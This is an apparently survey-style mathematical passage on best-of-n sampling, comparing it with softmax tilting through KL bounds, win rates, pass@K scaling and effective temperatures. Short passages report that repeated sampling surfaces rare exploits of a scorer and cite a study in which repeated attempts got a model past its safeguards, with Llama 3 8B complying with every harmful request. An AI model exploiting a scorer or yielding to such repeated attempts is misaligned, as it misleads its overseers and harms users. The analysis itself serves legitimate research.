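Phan and colleagues offer an alternative that uses only the candidates' scores. For soft best-of-n, they take log n minus the entropy of the softmax weights on the n candidates, and average this over batches. They prove that the average is an upper bound on the divergence of soft best-of-n and exceeds the divergence of the full tilt by less than log 2. An extensive numerical search suggests that the maximum excess may be nearer 0.15 nats.

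For ordinary best-of-n, their quantity becomes log n minus the average logarithm of the number of draws that tie for the highest score. Without ties it reduces to log n, which is almost a nat too high for large n. It works well for coarse scores such as pass or fail. For the fair coin at n = 64, it gives 0.70 nats, and the true value is 0.69.

### No probability grows more than n-fold

Best-of-n can select an action only if it appears among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times the action's base probability. So best-of-n makes any action, or any set of actions, at most n times as likely as before. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million draws, best-of-64 gives one at most 64 times in a million, even if the scorer rates dangerous answers highest.

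*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* uses this n-fold bound to limit the damage from a flawed score. *ExpBoN* (2026) proves the same bound for a variant that adds random noise to the scores before picking the highest. An exponential tilt has no comparable bound unless one also knows the range of the scores, because scaling up the scores can bring the top action's growth factor arbitrarily close to 1/p.

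The n-fold bound immediately implies a KL divergence of at most log n. Mroueh connects this bound with the sharper formula through the Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter α that puts more weight on the outputs whose probability has grown the most as α increases. For best-of-n, the divergence of order α is at most

log(nᵅ / (α(n − 1) + 1)) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1 this becomes log n − (n − 1)/n, and as α goes to infinity it becomes log n. The same method gives bounds on other measures of distance.

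| Measure | Bound | n = 4 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from the base policy | log n − (n − 1)/n | 0.64 | 3.17 |
| Rényi divergence, α = 2 | log(n²/(2n − 1)) | 0.83 | 3.47 |
| Rényi divergence, α → ∞ | log n | 1.39 | 4.16 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| KL with the policies swapped | n − 1 − log n | 1.61 | 58.8 |

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event, so best-of-4 can change an event's probability by at most 47 percentage points. For n = 2 the bound is 25 points, and the fair coin reaches it, since best-of-2 raises the probability of the better outcome from 50% to 75%.

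The last row gives the swapped divergence, which is that of the base policy from the best-of-n policy. It grows without limit, almost in proportion to n, because selection makes low-scoring actions very rare and this direction gives heavy weight to actions that the base policy still takes. In the three-action example with n = 4, it is 1.12 nats, three times the usual divergence. Whether best-of-n stays close to its base policy therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. The usual divergence gives little weight to behaviour that best-of-n nearly eliminates, so the swapped one is more useful when losing that behaviour matters.

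### The win rate against the base policy

Another measure of the change is the win rate, which is how often one best-of-n output scores higher than one fresh draw from the base policy, counting a tie as half a win. Beirami and colleagues proved that this rate is at most n/(n + 1). To see why, suppose that there are no ties. Each of the n + 1 draws is then equally likely to score highest, and best-of-n loses only if the fresh draw does. Best-of-4 therefore wins at most 80% of the time, and best-of-64 at most 98.5%.

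Ties keep the win rate below this bound when there are few actions. Best-of-4 in the three-action example wins only 66.2% of the time, because the base policy usually picks the top action too. With distinct scores, the win rate approaches 1 − p/2 as n grows, where p is the base policy's probability of the top action. This limit is 66.7% here and 75% for the fair coin. When every output is rare, the win rate is close to the bound, under a milder condition than the KL formula needs. If no output has probability above δ, the shortfall is at most (n − 1)δ/2, or about three percentage points for n = 64 and δ = 0.001.

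Comparing win rate with KL divergence shows how much a method gains for how far it moves from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a method that keeps drawing until a sample reaches a fixed score threshold. Suppose the scores are continuous and the threshold admits the top quarter of samples. This method then needs four draws on average, the same number as best-of-4, and wins 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4. However, its divergence is 1.39 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. If a looser threshold lowers the divergence to 0.64 nats, the win rate falls to 73.5%, so best-of-4 wins more often at the same divergence.

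Best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. In the three-outcome example from the previous section, its win rate is nearly the highest that any policy can achieve at the same KL. Beirami and colleagues also conjecture that best-of-n on a finite menu never has a higher win rate than best-of-n with continuous scores at the same KL. The fair coin is consistent with this conjecture. As n grows, best-of-n on the coin approaches a 75% win rate at 0.69 nats, while continuous scores give an 81% win rate at the same divergence, with a fractional n of about 4.3.

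## How fast does the top action take over as n grows?

Best-of-n misses the top action only if all n draws miss it. If the base policy produces the top action with probability p, each draw misses with probability 1 − p, so

P_n(top) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The general formula F_i^n − F_{i−1}^n gives 1 − (1 − p)^n for the top action, because F = 1 for that action and F = 1 − p for the one below it. The other actions affect this probability only through p. If several actions tie for the highest score, p is their combined probability.

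### How many samples it takes

To bring the failure rate (1 − p)^n down to ε, set the two equal and take logarithms:

n = ln ε / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is about ln(1/ε)/p. A 95% chance of selecting the top action therefore takes about 3/p samples, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6/p. The table gives exact values, rounded up.

| Base probability p | n for 95% | n for 99% | n for 99.9% |
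|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

The number of samples needed depends much more on how rare the top action is than on the target failure rate. Making the top action ten times rarer multiplies that number by about ten, while cutting the failure rate from 5% to 0.1% multiplies it by only about 2.3.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, proved a version of this rule for best-of-n ranked by the model's own log-probability. Since 1 − p is never more than exp(−p), ln(1/ε)/p samples are always enough. Their result also covers the case where any response almost as likely as the most likely one is acceptable, and p is then the combined probability of all such responses. If ten near-equal answers have probability 0.001 each, p is 0.01, and a 95% chance of drawing at least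 one of them takes 299 samples instead of the 2,995 needed for a single answer.

The rule also applies when the top action is unwanted, such as an exploit of the scorer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. An exploit with a base probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 1% chance of appearing among 1,000 samples and a 63% chance among 100,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the same arithmetic in a proof, where an action with a base probability of at least 3/n has a more than 95% chance of appearing among n draws.

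### From linear growth to exponential decay

Suppose the top action has a base probability of one in a thousand.

| n | Probability of the top action | Odds, relative to a single draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 105 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1,718 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 148,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 22 million |

While np is small, the draws rarely contain the top action twice, so each new draw adds almost its full p to the probability of success. The probability and the odds both grow about n-fold. Once np passes 1, most new draws are redundant because the top action has already been drawn. The probability levels off near 1, and the failure rate shrinks by a factor of about e for every further 1/p draws.

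Two simple bounds, which *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives for repeated attempts at a task, enclose the curve:

1 − exp(−np) ≤ P_n(top) ≤ np.

At np = 0.1 the lower and upper bounds are 9.5% and 10%, so either is a good approximation. At np = 3 the lower bound is 95% and the upper bound is useless.

If the policy picks the top action with probability p in a single draw, the odds that best-of-n selects it over all other actions are exactly (1 − p)^(−n) − 1. These odds are at least n times the single-draw odds, even though no action's probability can grow more than n-fold.

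With continuous scores there may be no single top action, but the formula still applies to the top fraction δ of the distribution. Gui and colleagues use it to show that when n is small, the best-of-n result depends little on the extreme top. Suppose two situations differ only in the true quality of the actions in the top fraction δ. The expected quality of the best-of-n result then differs by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the range of possible quality. With n = 10, even a complete change in the top 0.1% of actions can shift the expected quality by at most about 1% of the range. The change starts to matter when n is around 1/δ, which is 1,000 in this example.

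### Two actions

With only two actions, best-of-n always turns one softmax policy into another. Let the better action a have utility higher by Δ. The worse action b has base probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), and best-of-n returns it only if all n draws produce it. The new log-odds in favour of a are therefore

log((1 + exp(βΔ))^n − 1).

Dividing by Δ gives the new inverse temperature. The last column of this table divides that by the original β.

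| βΔ | One draw picks a | Best-of-10 picks b | β multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 1 time in 1,077 | 698 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1 time in 1,710 | 74 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1 time in 505,000 | 13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 time in 5.5 × 10²¹ | 10 |

The multiplier is at least n. Suppose a stricter rule draws n actions, accepts the result only if all n are the same, and otherwise draws a new batch. The chance that all n draws produce a given action is proportional to exp(βU)^n = exp(nβU), so this rule gives a softmax policy at inverse temperature nβ. Best-of-n makes the same choice from unanimous batches, but it also uses mixed batches and always picks a from them, so it favours a more strongly.

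How much this adds depends on how common mixed batches are. At βΔ = 5, about 94% of batches of ten contain only action a, so best-of-10 barely differs from the unanimity rule and the multiplier is 10.01. At βΔ = 0.1, 99.8% of batches are mixed, and best-of-10 picks action a 99.94% of the time, compared with 73.1% under the unanimity rule.

Training with a KL penalty behaves like the unanimity rule. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) considers raters who prefer one of two answers 80% of the time. In theory, a model that starts out indifferent between the answers and is trained on these preferences with a typical KL penalty ends up with the raters' odds raised to the tenth power, which is 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Best-of-10 applied to a policy that picks the better answer 80% of the time gives odds of 5¹⁰ −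 1, or nearly ten million to one.

### Why the smallest gaps gain most

Selection depends only on which score is higher. As the gap shrinks towards zero, the base policy approaches choosing each action half the time, but best-of-10 still picks the better action about 1,023 times in 1,024. The log-odds after selection therefore stay near 6.9 while the log-odds before selection go to zero, so their ratio grows without limit. For a gap with βΔ equal to one in a million, best-of-10 effectively multiplies the inverse temperature by almost seven million.

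Tied actions keep their original odds, so the effect disappears when the gap is exactly zero. This differs from a softmax policy, whose probabilities change smoothly as the gap passes through zero. The large multipliers for small gaps assume that the scorer ranks the actions correctly, which is hardest when their scores are close.

When an outside score ranks the actions differently from the base policy, a may be the less likely of the two. The formula still works with a's base log-odds in place of βΔ. Suppose a has a 0.67% chance in one draw, which gives log-odds of −5. Best-of-10 raises them to −2.67, an increase of 2.33, which is close to log 10. Selection therefore adds about log n to the top action's log-odds when that action is rare, and multiplies them by about n when it is very likely.

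### Many rivals

If a menu has many mediocre actions, p can be small even when the top action is clearly better than each of them. Suppose there are 1,000 other actions, all with the same utility, and βΔ = 1. The base policy then picks the top action 2.7 times as often as any one of the others, but only 0.27% of the time overall. Since the other actions are tied, they remain equally likely after selection, and the result is again an exact softmax policy.

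| n | Probability of the top action | β multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 1 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 23.8% | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 93.4% | 9.6 |
| 1,104 | 95.0% | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 34 |

Selecting the top action with 95% probability takes about 1,100 samples, or only about a tenfold rise in β. With a single rival at the same gap, it would take three samples, or about a threefold rise in β.

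For the top action to be selected with a given probability, the number of samples best-of-n needs grows in proportion to the number of other actions, because the top action must be drawn at least once. In a softmax policy, the required βΔ grows only with the logarithm of that number, because the top action's weight is exponential in β. With a million other actions and a starting βΔ of 1, reaching 95% takes either 1.1 million samples or an increase in βΔ to 16.8.

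In the early rows of the table, each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 to βΔ, so best-of-n lowers the temperature slowly. Once the top action usually appears in the batch, βΔ grows linearly with n, but by only p = 0.0027 per sample.

### Why averages over many tasks improve more slowly

The failure rate for any single choice therefore falls exponentially with n. On language model benchmarks, the average failure rate falls much more slowly because the tasks have very different values of p.

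The usual measure is pass@K, the chance that at least one of K samples is correct. It equals the success rate of best-of-K with a perfect scorer, where all correct answers tie for the highest score and p is the chance that one sample is correct. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Large Language Monkeys* on mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs and requests from GitHub, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every issue had a 15.9% success rate per attempt, 20 attempts per issue would have solved 97% of them.

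Brown and colleagues found that coverage, their term for the average of pass@K over problems, often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of K. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small model, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. They fitted many of their curves with the formula exp(aK^b), where a and b are constants for each model and benchmark. Under this formula, when most problems are solved, the unsolved share falls as a power of K. The fit was loose for some curves, and the Pythia family of models solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 samples per problem.

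Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how failure rates that fall exponentially on each problem could produce a power law on average. They first confirmed that the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem or request, using 128 of the mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests from a study of repeated attempts to get past models' safeguards.

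The explanation is in the hardest problems. After K attempts, the problems with p well above 1/K are nearly all solved, and the remaining failures come mostly from those with p around 1/K or lower. The average failure rate therefore depends on how many such problems there are. Let f(p) be the density of success rates across problems, and suppose that near zero it behaves like C × p^(b−1), with b positive. For large K, (1 − p)^K is close to exp(−Kp), and substituting z = Kp gives

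average failure ≈ C × K^(−b) × ∫ z^(b−1) exp(−z) dz = C Γ(b) K^(−b),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and Γ is the gamma function. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density of success rates must have this shape near zero.

In the simplest example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average failure rate after K attempts per problem is exactly 1/(K + 1). Reaching an average success rate of 95% takes 19 attempts per problem, 99% takes 99 and 99.9% takes 999. A single problem with p = 0.5, the average of that distribution, reaches the same three levels in 5, 7 and 10 attempts.

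A benchmark without this tail of very hard problems improves faster. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that average failure falls faster than any power of K if success rates close to zero are rare enough. Schaeffer and colleagues found a case like this in the data on harmful requests, where Meta's Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the sampling budget. There was therefore no hard tail, and the model's average failure fell faster than a power law.

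A finite benchmark's average failure rate cannot follow a power law forever, because it is a sum of finitely many exponentials and the hardest solvable problem's term eventually dominates. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, found an extreme example in the data of Brown and colleagues. Among 127 grade-school mathematics problems, one had a success rate of 13 in 10,000 and all the others were above 20%. Beyond about 50 attempts, almost all the remaining failure comes from that one problem, so the average curve is very nearly its exponential divided by 127.

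### Extrapolating from few samples

Fitting a power law to results from a few samples per problem often fails to predict the result for thousands. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. A power law generally holds only when the number of samples, K, is large, and at small K a different term can dominate the curve and give the wrong slope. The points on the curve also come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, whereas an ordinary straight-line fit assumes they are independent. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution of success rates to the number of successes on each problem and allocate more samples to the hardest problems.

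Singh and Singh show that any such forecast depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If an evaluation draws 16 samples per problem, a problem with a success rate of one in a thousand and a problem with a rate of one in ten thousand will both almost always show zero successes, yet after 1,000 attempts the first is probably solved and the second probably isn't. Adding more problems with 16 samples each doesn't remove this ambiguity, so a forecast for a large K depends on what it assumes about problems the model almost never solves. On four datasets from Brown and colleagues, 16 samples per problem left the failure rate at K = 1,000 uncertain by factors ranging from 1.5 to more than 2,600, even after Singh and Singh removed the ordinary noise from having few problems. By one of their estimates, the beta forecast understated the remaining failure rate on the grade-school problems by a factor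 of at least 85.

The hard tail also affects how to spend a fixed number of samples. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) consider sampling each problem until it is solved before moving to the next. If the exponent b is below 1, which they describe as the more common case, the average number of attempts across problems is infinite, even though each problem takes a finite number on average. The number of problems solved then grows only as the budget to the power b. They prove that it is better to try each unsolved problem once, drop those solved, and repeat.

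### The hardness of a question

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, define a question's hardness as

H = −1 / ln(1 − P),

where P is the chance that one sample is correct. This is the number of samples that gives a success rate of 1 − 1/e, or 63%. For small P it is almost the same as 1/P: a question with a 1% success rate has a hardness of 99.5. The failure rate after K samples is then exactly exp(−K/H), and the sample count for a failure rate ε is exactly H × ln(1/ε), with no need for P to be small. The menu with 1,000 rivals has a hardness of 368, and three times that gives the 1,104 samples in the table.

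After K samples, another sample helps most on questions with hardness H equal to K. Much easier questions are already solved, and much harder ones are unlikely to be solved by a single extra sample. Orly and colleagues call this the Goldilocks effect. If K is α times a question's hardness, the gain from an extra sample is α × exp(1 − α) times the gain at H = K. This ratio stays above 1/e, or 37%, for α between 0.16 and 3.15, a roughly twentyfold range of hardness. At K = 100, that range runs from a hardness of about 32 to 630, or single-sample success rates from 3.1% down to 0.16%.

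As K grows, this range shifts towards harder questions. A power law in the average therefore describes how many questions there are at each level of hardness, and we can infer little from it about how fast selection sharpens any one choice. Hardness also depends on the sampling temperature, so Orly and colleagues define a question's overall hardness as its lowest value at any temperature.

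## Which inverse temperature does best-of-n correspond to?

The effective inverse temperature of best-of-n depends on what the softmax policy has to match and on how the base policy spreads probability over utilities. For one family of score distributions, best-of-n from a softmax policy at β gives exactly a softmax policy at nβ. For others, the effective inverse temperature grows much more slowly than n, and for some it doesn't exist.

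### Four ways to match

Suppose the score is the utility that the softmax policy already uses. To define β_eff, we can match a softmax policy to the best-of-n result on any of these measures:

1. the log-odds between a chosen pair of actions
2. the probability of the top action
3. the mean utility
4. the KL divergence from the base policy.

For a pair of actions, β_eff is the best-of-n log-odds divided by the utility gap. The other three measures keep increasing as a softmax policy's inverse temperature rises above β, so on a finite menu exactly one inverse temperature matches best-of-n on each measure. If the score comes from outside the policy, the same definitions give a tilt strength λ in place of β_eff − β.

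In the three-action example, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, best-of-4 gives these values:

| What the softmax policy matches | β_eff |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of 2 against 1 | 4.370 |
| Log-odds of 1 against 0 | 5.248 |
| Log-odds of 2 against 0 | 4.809 |
| Probability of the top action | 4.377 |
| Mean utility | 4.384 |
| KL divergence from the base policy | 4.385 |

The last three values nearly agree because best-of-4 almost never picks the worst action, so all three depend mostly on the upper pair. But no single temperature reproduces the whole distribution. A softmax policy at inverse temperature 4.384 matches best-of-4's mean utility but picks the worst action 0.015% of the time, more than twice as often as best-of-4.

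Matching the mean utility has a special justification, because it also gives the softmax policy closest to the best-of-n result in KL divergence. Write b for the inverse temperature of a candidate softmax policy and Z(b) for its normalising sum. The divergence from the best-of-n result to this policy is

KL = log Z(b) − b × (mean utility of best-of-n) − (entropy of best-of-n).

The derivative of log Z(b) is the softmax policy's mean utility, so the derivative of the whole expression is zero exactly when the two means agree. The second derivative is the variance of utility under the softmax policy, which is positive, so this point is the minimum. *Digitized Counterdiabatic Quantum Sampling* (Hegade, Kortikar and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof for energies instead of utilities and uses it to fit a temperature to a quantum computer's output. In one of the paper's simulations, the fitted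 curve resembled the whole energy distribution but was less accurate for the lowest-energy states, which correspond to the best actions here.

Matching the mean also splits the KL divergence of best-of-n from its base policy into the divergence of the matched softmax policy from the base policy and the divergence of best-of-n from the matched softmax policy. In the example, the two parts are 0.35233 and 0.00003 nats, so a lower temperature accounts for nearly all of the change. Since the second part is never negative, matching the KL divergence always gives a β_eff at least as high as matching the mean.

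### When one temperature fits exactly

For continuous scores, best-of-n multiplies the base density at utility u by n × F(u)^(n−1). Between two actions with nearly equal utilities around u, the new log-odds per unit of utility are therefore

β + (n − 1) × (slope of log F at u).

We can think of this as a local inverse temperature. Best-of-n selection gives a softmax policy only if this inverse temperature is the same at every u, which requires log F to be linear in u.

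Balasundaram and Rameshwar proved this as a theorem. Let n be at least 2, and suppose that two independent draws never have the same score. The best-of-n distribution is then an exponential tilt of the base policy by the score if and only if there are a maximum score M and a rate c > 0 such that

F(u) = exp(c(u − M)) for u ≤ M, and F(u) = 1 above M.

The shortfall M − u must follow an exponential distribution with rate c, and the tilt strength is then λ = (n − 1)c.

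For the "only if" direction, suppose the two policies are equal. They must then multiply the base density by the same factor:

n × F(u)^(n−1) = exp(λu) / A,

where A is the average of exp(λU) under the base policy. Taking logarithms and dividing by n − 1 shows that log F is a straight line with slope c = λ/(n − 1). A distribution function cannot exceed 1, so the line must stop at some M where F reaches 1.

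To prove the "if" direction, we start from the exponential form and choose λ = (n − 1)c. The average A is then exp(λM) × c/(c + λ) = exp(λM)/n. The tilt therefore multiplies the base density by n × exp(λ(u − M)) = n × F(u)^(n−1), which is the best-of-n factor.

The rate c does not depend on n, so a score distribution that gives an exact tilt for one n does so for every n.

A softmax policy can meet this condition. Suppose the available actions are spread evenly in utility below a maximum M, with equally many in every interval of a given length and no lower limit. A softmax policy with β > 0 then has a density proportional to exp(βu), so F(u) = exp(β(u − M)) and c = β. Best-of-n adds a tilt of strength (n − 1)β, and therefore

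β_eff = β + (n − 1)β = nβ.

The waiting times used for the KL formula give the same result. The shortfalls of the n draws are exponential with rate β, so the smallest is exponential with rate nβ. Every pair of actions, the mean utility and the KL divergence all give the same β_eff.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar conclude that exact equality occurs only for continuous distributions. This depends on their assumption that draws never tie, which excludes any menu where the same action can appear twice. With repeats allowed, two actions always give an exact softmax policy, and so does an endless ladder of actions with utilities M, M − h, M − 2h and so on. In a softmax policy on this ladder, each action is r = exp(−βh) times as likely as the one above it. The action j rungs below the top has quantile r^j, so best-of-n selects it with probability

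r^(nj) − r^(n(j+1)) = (1 − r^n) × (r^n)^j.

Each rung is now r^n times as likely as the one above, which is a softmax policy at exactly nβ.

The three-action example is the top of such a ladder without the lower rungs, which is why its β_eff is about 4.38 instead of 4. With ten rungs, the log-odds of the top pair give a β_eff of 4.0003. The bottom pair gives 5.25 for any number of rungs, but best-of-4 on ten rungs selects one of the bottom two only about once in 10¹⁴ tries.

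Balasundaram and Rameshwar also measured how far a finite version of their continuous example falls short of equality. The finite version has d equally likely actions, with utilities proportional to the logarithms of 1/d, 2/d and so on up to 1. For n of at least 4 and large d, the divergence from the best-of-n distribution to the tilt is about n/(8(n − 2)d²) nats, which is 0.000016 nats for n = 10 and d = 100.

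### How β_eff grows when the top is bounded

For other score distributions, we can match the mean utility, which requires the expected utility of the best of n draws. *The Price of Isolation* (2026), a study of online matching platforms, states the classical result on how that maximum behaves.

As n grows, the suitably rescaled maximum of n draws can approach only three kinds of limiting distribution. The first arises from scores with a finite maximum, the second mostly from scores with light, unbounded tails, and the third from scores with heavy tails.

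Suppose there is a maximum and the number of actions at distance δ below it grows as δ^(k−1). The even spread is the case k = 1. If a choice has two independent parts, each with options spread evenly below its best, then k = 2, because a larger total shortfall can be split between the parts in more ways.

In a softmax policy at inverse temperature b, the shortfall has a density proportional to δ^(k−1) × exp(−bδ), and its mean is k/b. For best-of-n, let Cδ^k be the approximate probability that one draw lands within a small distance δ of the maximum. All n draws miss by more than δ with probability of about exp(−nCδ^k), which gives a mean shortfall of Γ(1 + 1/k) × (nC)^(−1/k), where Γ is the gamma function. Setting the two means equal gives

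β_eff ≈ k × (nC)^(1/k) / Γ(1 + 1/k).

So β_eff grows as n^(1/k). Doubling β_eff takes twice as many samples when k = 1, four times as many when k = 2 and eight times as many when k = 3. If the k = 2 pattern continues without a lower limit, β_eff is about 1.6β√n for large n. Best-of-100 then multiplies β by about 15, compared with 100 for the even spread.

### Gaussian scores

Suppose the scores under the base policy follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting it by λ raises the mean by λσ² and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Best-of-n raises the mean by m_n × σ, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Therefore λ = m_n/σ, and

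β_eff = β + m_n/σ.

m_n is 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 for n = 10, 100 and 1,000. It grows roughly as √(2 log n) for large n and reaches 5 at about two million samples.

A softmax policy over a Gaussian menu with standard deviation σ has the same spread at every inverse temperature β, so best-of-n selection adds a fixed amount to β instead of multiplying it. For example, best-of-100 adds 2.51/σ whether β starts at 0 or at 10.

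Matching the KL divergence gives slightly higher values. Choi and colleagues show that the derivative of a tilt's divergence with respect to λ is λ times the variance of the score. For Gaussian scores the variance stays at σ², so the divergence is λ²σ²/2. Setting this equal to the best-of-n divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives λσ = 1.67, 2.69 and 3.44 for the same three values of n.

Mroueh proved that if the base scores have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, no policy can raise the mean score by more than σ√(2 × KL), where KL is the policy's divergence from the base policy. A tilt of Gaussian scores reaches this limit exactly. For the same scores, best-of-n reaches 92% of the limit at its own KL when n = 10 and 94% when n = 1,000.

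### Exponential and heavier tails

Now suppose the scores have an exponential upper tail, so that the density falls as exp(−au). For a score that is exponential throughout, the expected maximum of n draws is H_n/a, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is the nth harmonic number. A tilt of strength λ turns the rate a into a − λ and the mean into 1/(a − λ). Matching the means gives λ = a(1 − 1/H_n), and

β_eff = β + a(1 − 1/H_n).

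The effective inverse temperature levels off at β + a as n grows, although the mean utility keeps rising. Tilting the density by exp(λu) is impossible for λ ≥ a, because exp(λu) would grow at least as fast as the density falls and the total would be infinite.

For tails heavier than exponential, such as lognormal or Pareto, every positive λ has this problem, so no finite tilt exists. Best-of-n is still well defined for such tails. For example, if the probability of a score above u is 1/u² for u ≥ 1, the expected best score grows as about 1.77√n. A real menu is finite, so a tilt of it does exist, but the result depends heavily on the highest score on the menu.

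| Scores under the base policy | β_eff | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions spread evenly below a maximum | nβ | 10β | 100β | 1,000β |
| Number of actions grows as δ below a maximum (k = 2) | about 1.6β√n | 4.3β | 15.1β | 49.6β |
| Gaussian with standard deviation σ | β + m_n/σ | β + 1.54/σ | β + 2.51/σ | β + 3.24/σ |
| Exponential with rate a | β + a(1 − 1/H_n) | β + 0.66a | β + 0.81a | β + 0.87a |
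| Heavier than exponential | none | none | none | none |

Gaussian and exponential scores have the same limiting distribution for their rescaled maximum, but β_eff has a ceiling only for exponential scores. This is because β_eff depends on how fast the log density falls in the tail. That rate keeps increasing for a Gaussian, settles at a for an exponential, and approaches zero for heavier tails. Gui and colleagues use the same rate to classify errors in a score.

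The Gaussian row may be the most relevant for language models. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined reward-model scores for various prompts and models. The main body of the distribution was often skewed, but the upper tail was close to a Gaussian. One illustration used 5,000 scores for each of two partial answers that a small Llama model wrote for a competition mathematics problem. For large n, the σ in the formula should be roughly that of the Gaussian fitted to the tail, since the skewed body has little effect on the highest score.

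### The same mean with a different shape

Even when the means match, the distributions can have quite different spreads. Tilting a Gaussian leaves its standard deviation σ unchanged, while the standard deviation of the best-of-n distribution falls to 0.59σ at n = 10, 0.43σ at n = 100 and 0.35σ at n = 1,000.

Best-of-100 and its matched tilt both average 2.51σ above the base mean. The tilt falls more than one σ below that average 16% of the time and more than one σ above it another 16%. For best-of-100, the figures are 0.1% and 2.2%. A softmax policy with the same mean therefore produces more poor choices and more exceptional ones than best-of-100.

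With σ = 1, best-of-100 raises the local inverse temperature above β by 28.5 for actions one standard deviation above the base mean, by 1.7 at 2.5 standard deviations, and by only 0.09 at 3.5. Selection therefore mostly filters out weaker actions, as it does on the log-quantile scale.

The best-of-n distribution also loses its symmetry. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) simulated the maximum of n normal draws and found that, after rescaling, it fitted a Gumbel distribution well from n = 32 onwards. The Gumbel distribution has a longer upper tail. Yano and colleagues note that the convergence is slow, so the approximation is less reliable for small n. At n = 10, it gives an expected maximum of 1.61 instead of the true 1.54.

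For Gaussian scores, the divergence from best-of-n to the matched tilt is 0.22 nats at n = 10, 0.47 at n = 100 and 0.66 at n = 1,000. These values are 11% to 16% of best-of-n's total divergence from the base policy, compared with about 0.01% in the three-action example.

The mismatch is larger for exponential scores. With a = 1 and n = 100, both distributions have a mean of 5.19, but the standard deviation is 1.28 for best-of-n and 5.19 for the tilt. The tilt gives a score below 1 about 17% of the time, while best-of-100 almost never does.

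*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also warns that best-of-n need not approximate the tilted distribution at finite n. Mroueh bounds the divergence between the two for bounded scores, but the bound grows exponentially with the tilt strength times the range of the scores. For evenly spread scores and n = 100, the bound exceeds 10¹⁰⁰ nats, so it is informative only for weak tilts.

The difference in shape may matter little for averages. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studied how the true reward improves as developers train a reward model on more comparisons. With best-of-n selection, the improvement grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Replacing best-of-n with an exponential tilt, approximated by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, gave the same pattern.

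### Finite menus end in linear growth

On any finite menu, β_eff for the top pair eventually grows in proportion to n. Let p be the base probability of the top action and Δ its gap over the second-best. For large n, best-of-n almost always picks the top action, and it picks the second-best with a probability of about (1 − p)^n. Dividing the log-odds by the gap gives

β_eff ≈ n × (−log(1 − p)) / Δ.

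In the three-action example this is 1.094 per sample. At n = 4 it gives 4.377, close to the exact 4.370.

For a pair of neighbours lower down, β_eff increases per sample by the logarithm of the ratio of their quantiles, divided by their gap, which is 1.313 for the lower pair in the example. The two values of β_eff therefore diverge as n grows, reaching 10.9 and 13.1 at n = 10. Drawing more samples never makes the odds fit a single temperature, but the lower pair matters less as n grows because best-of-n picks either of those actions increasingly rarely. The β_eff that matches mean utility approaches the top pair's value because the second-best action accounts for almost all of the remaining shortfall.

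When there are many actions, the top two can behave very differently from the average. Suppose a base policy with β = 0 chooses among 1,000 equally likely actions, with utilities at evenly spaced quantiles of a standard normal distribution. The utilities of the top two actions differ by 0.32.

| n | β_eff for the top pair | Continuous Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.24 |
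| 10,000 | 31 | 3.85 |

A batch of 100 samples contains both of the top two actions less than 1% of the time, so selection barely changes their relative odds, even though it raises the mean utility by about 2.5. With 10,000 samples, the batch almost always contains the top action, and the continuous formula no longer describes the result.

### The tilt with the highest win rate

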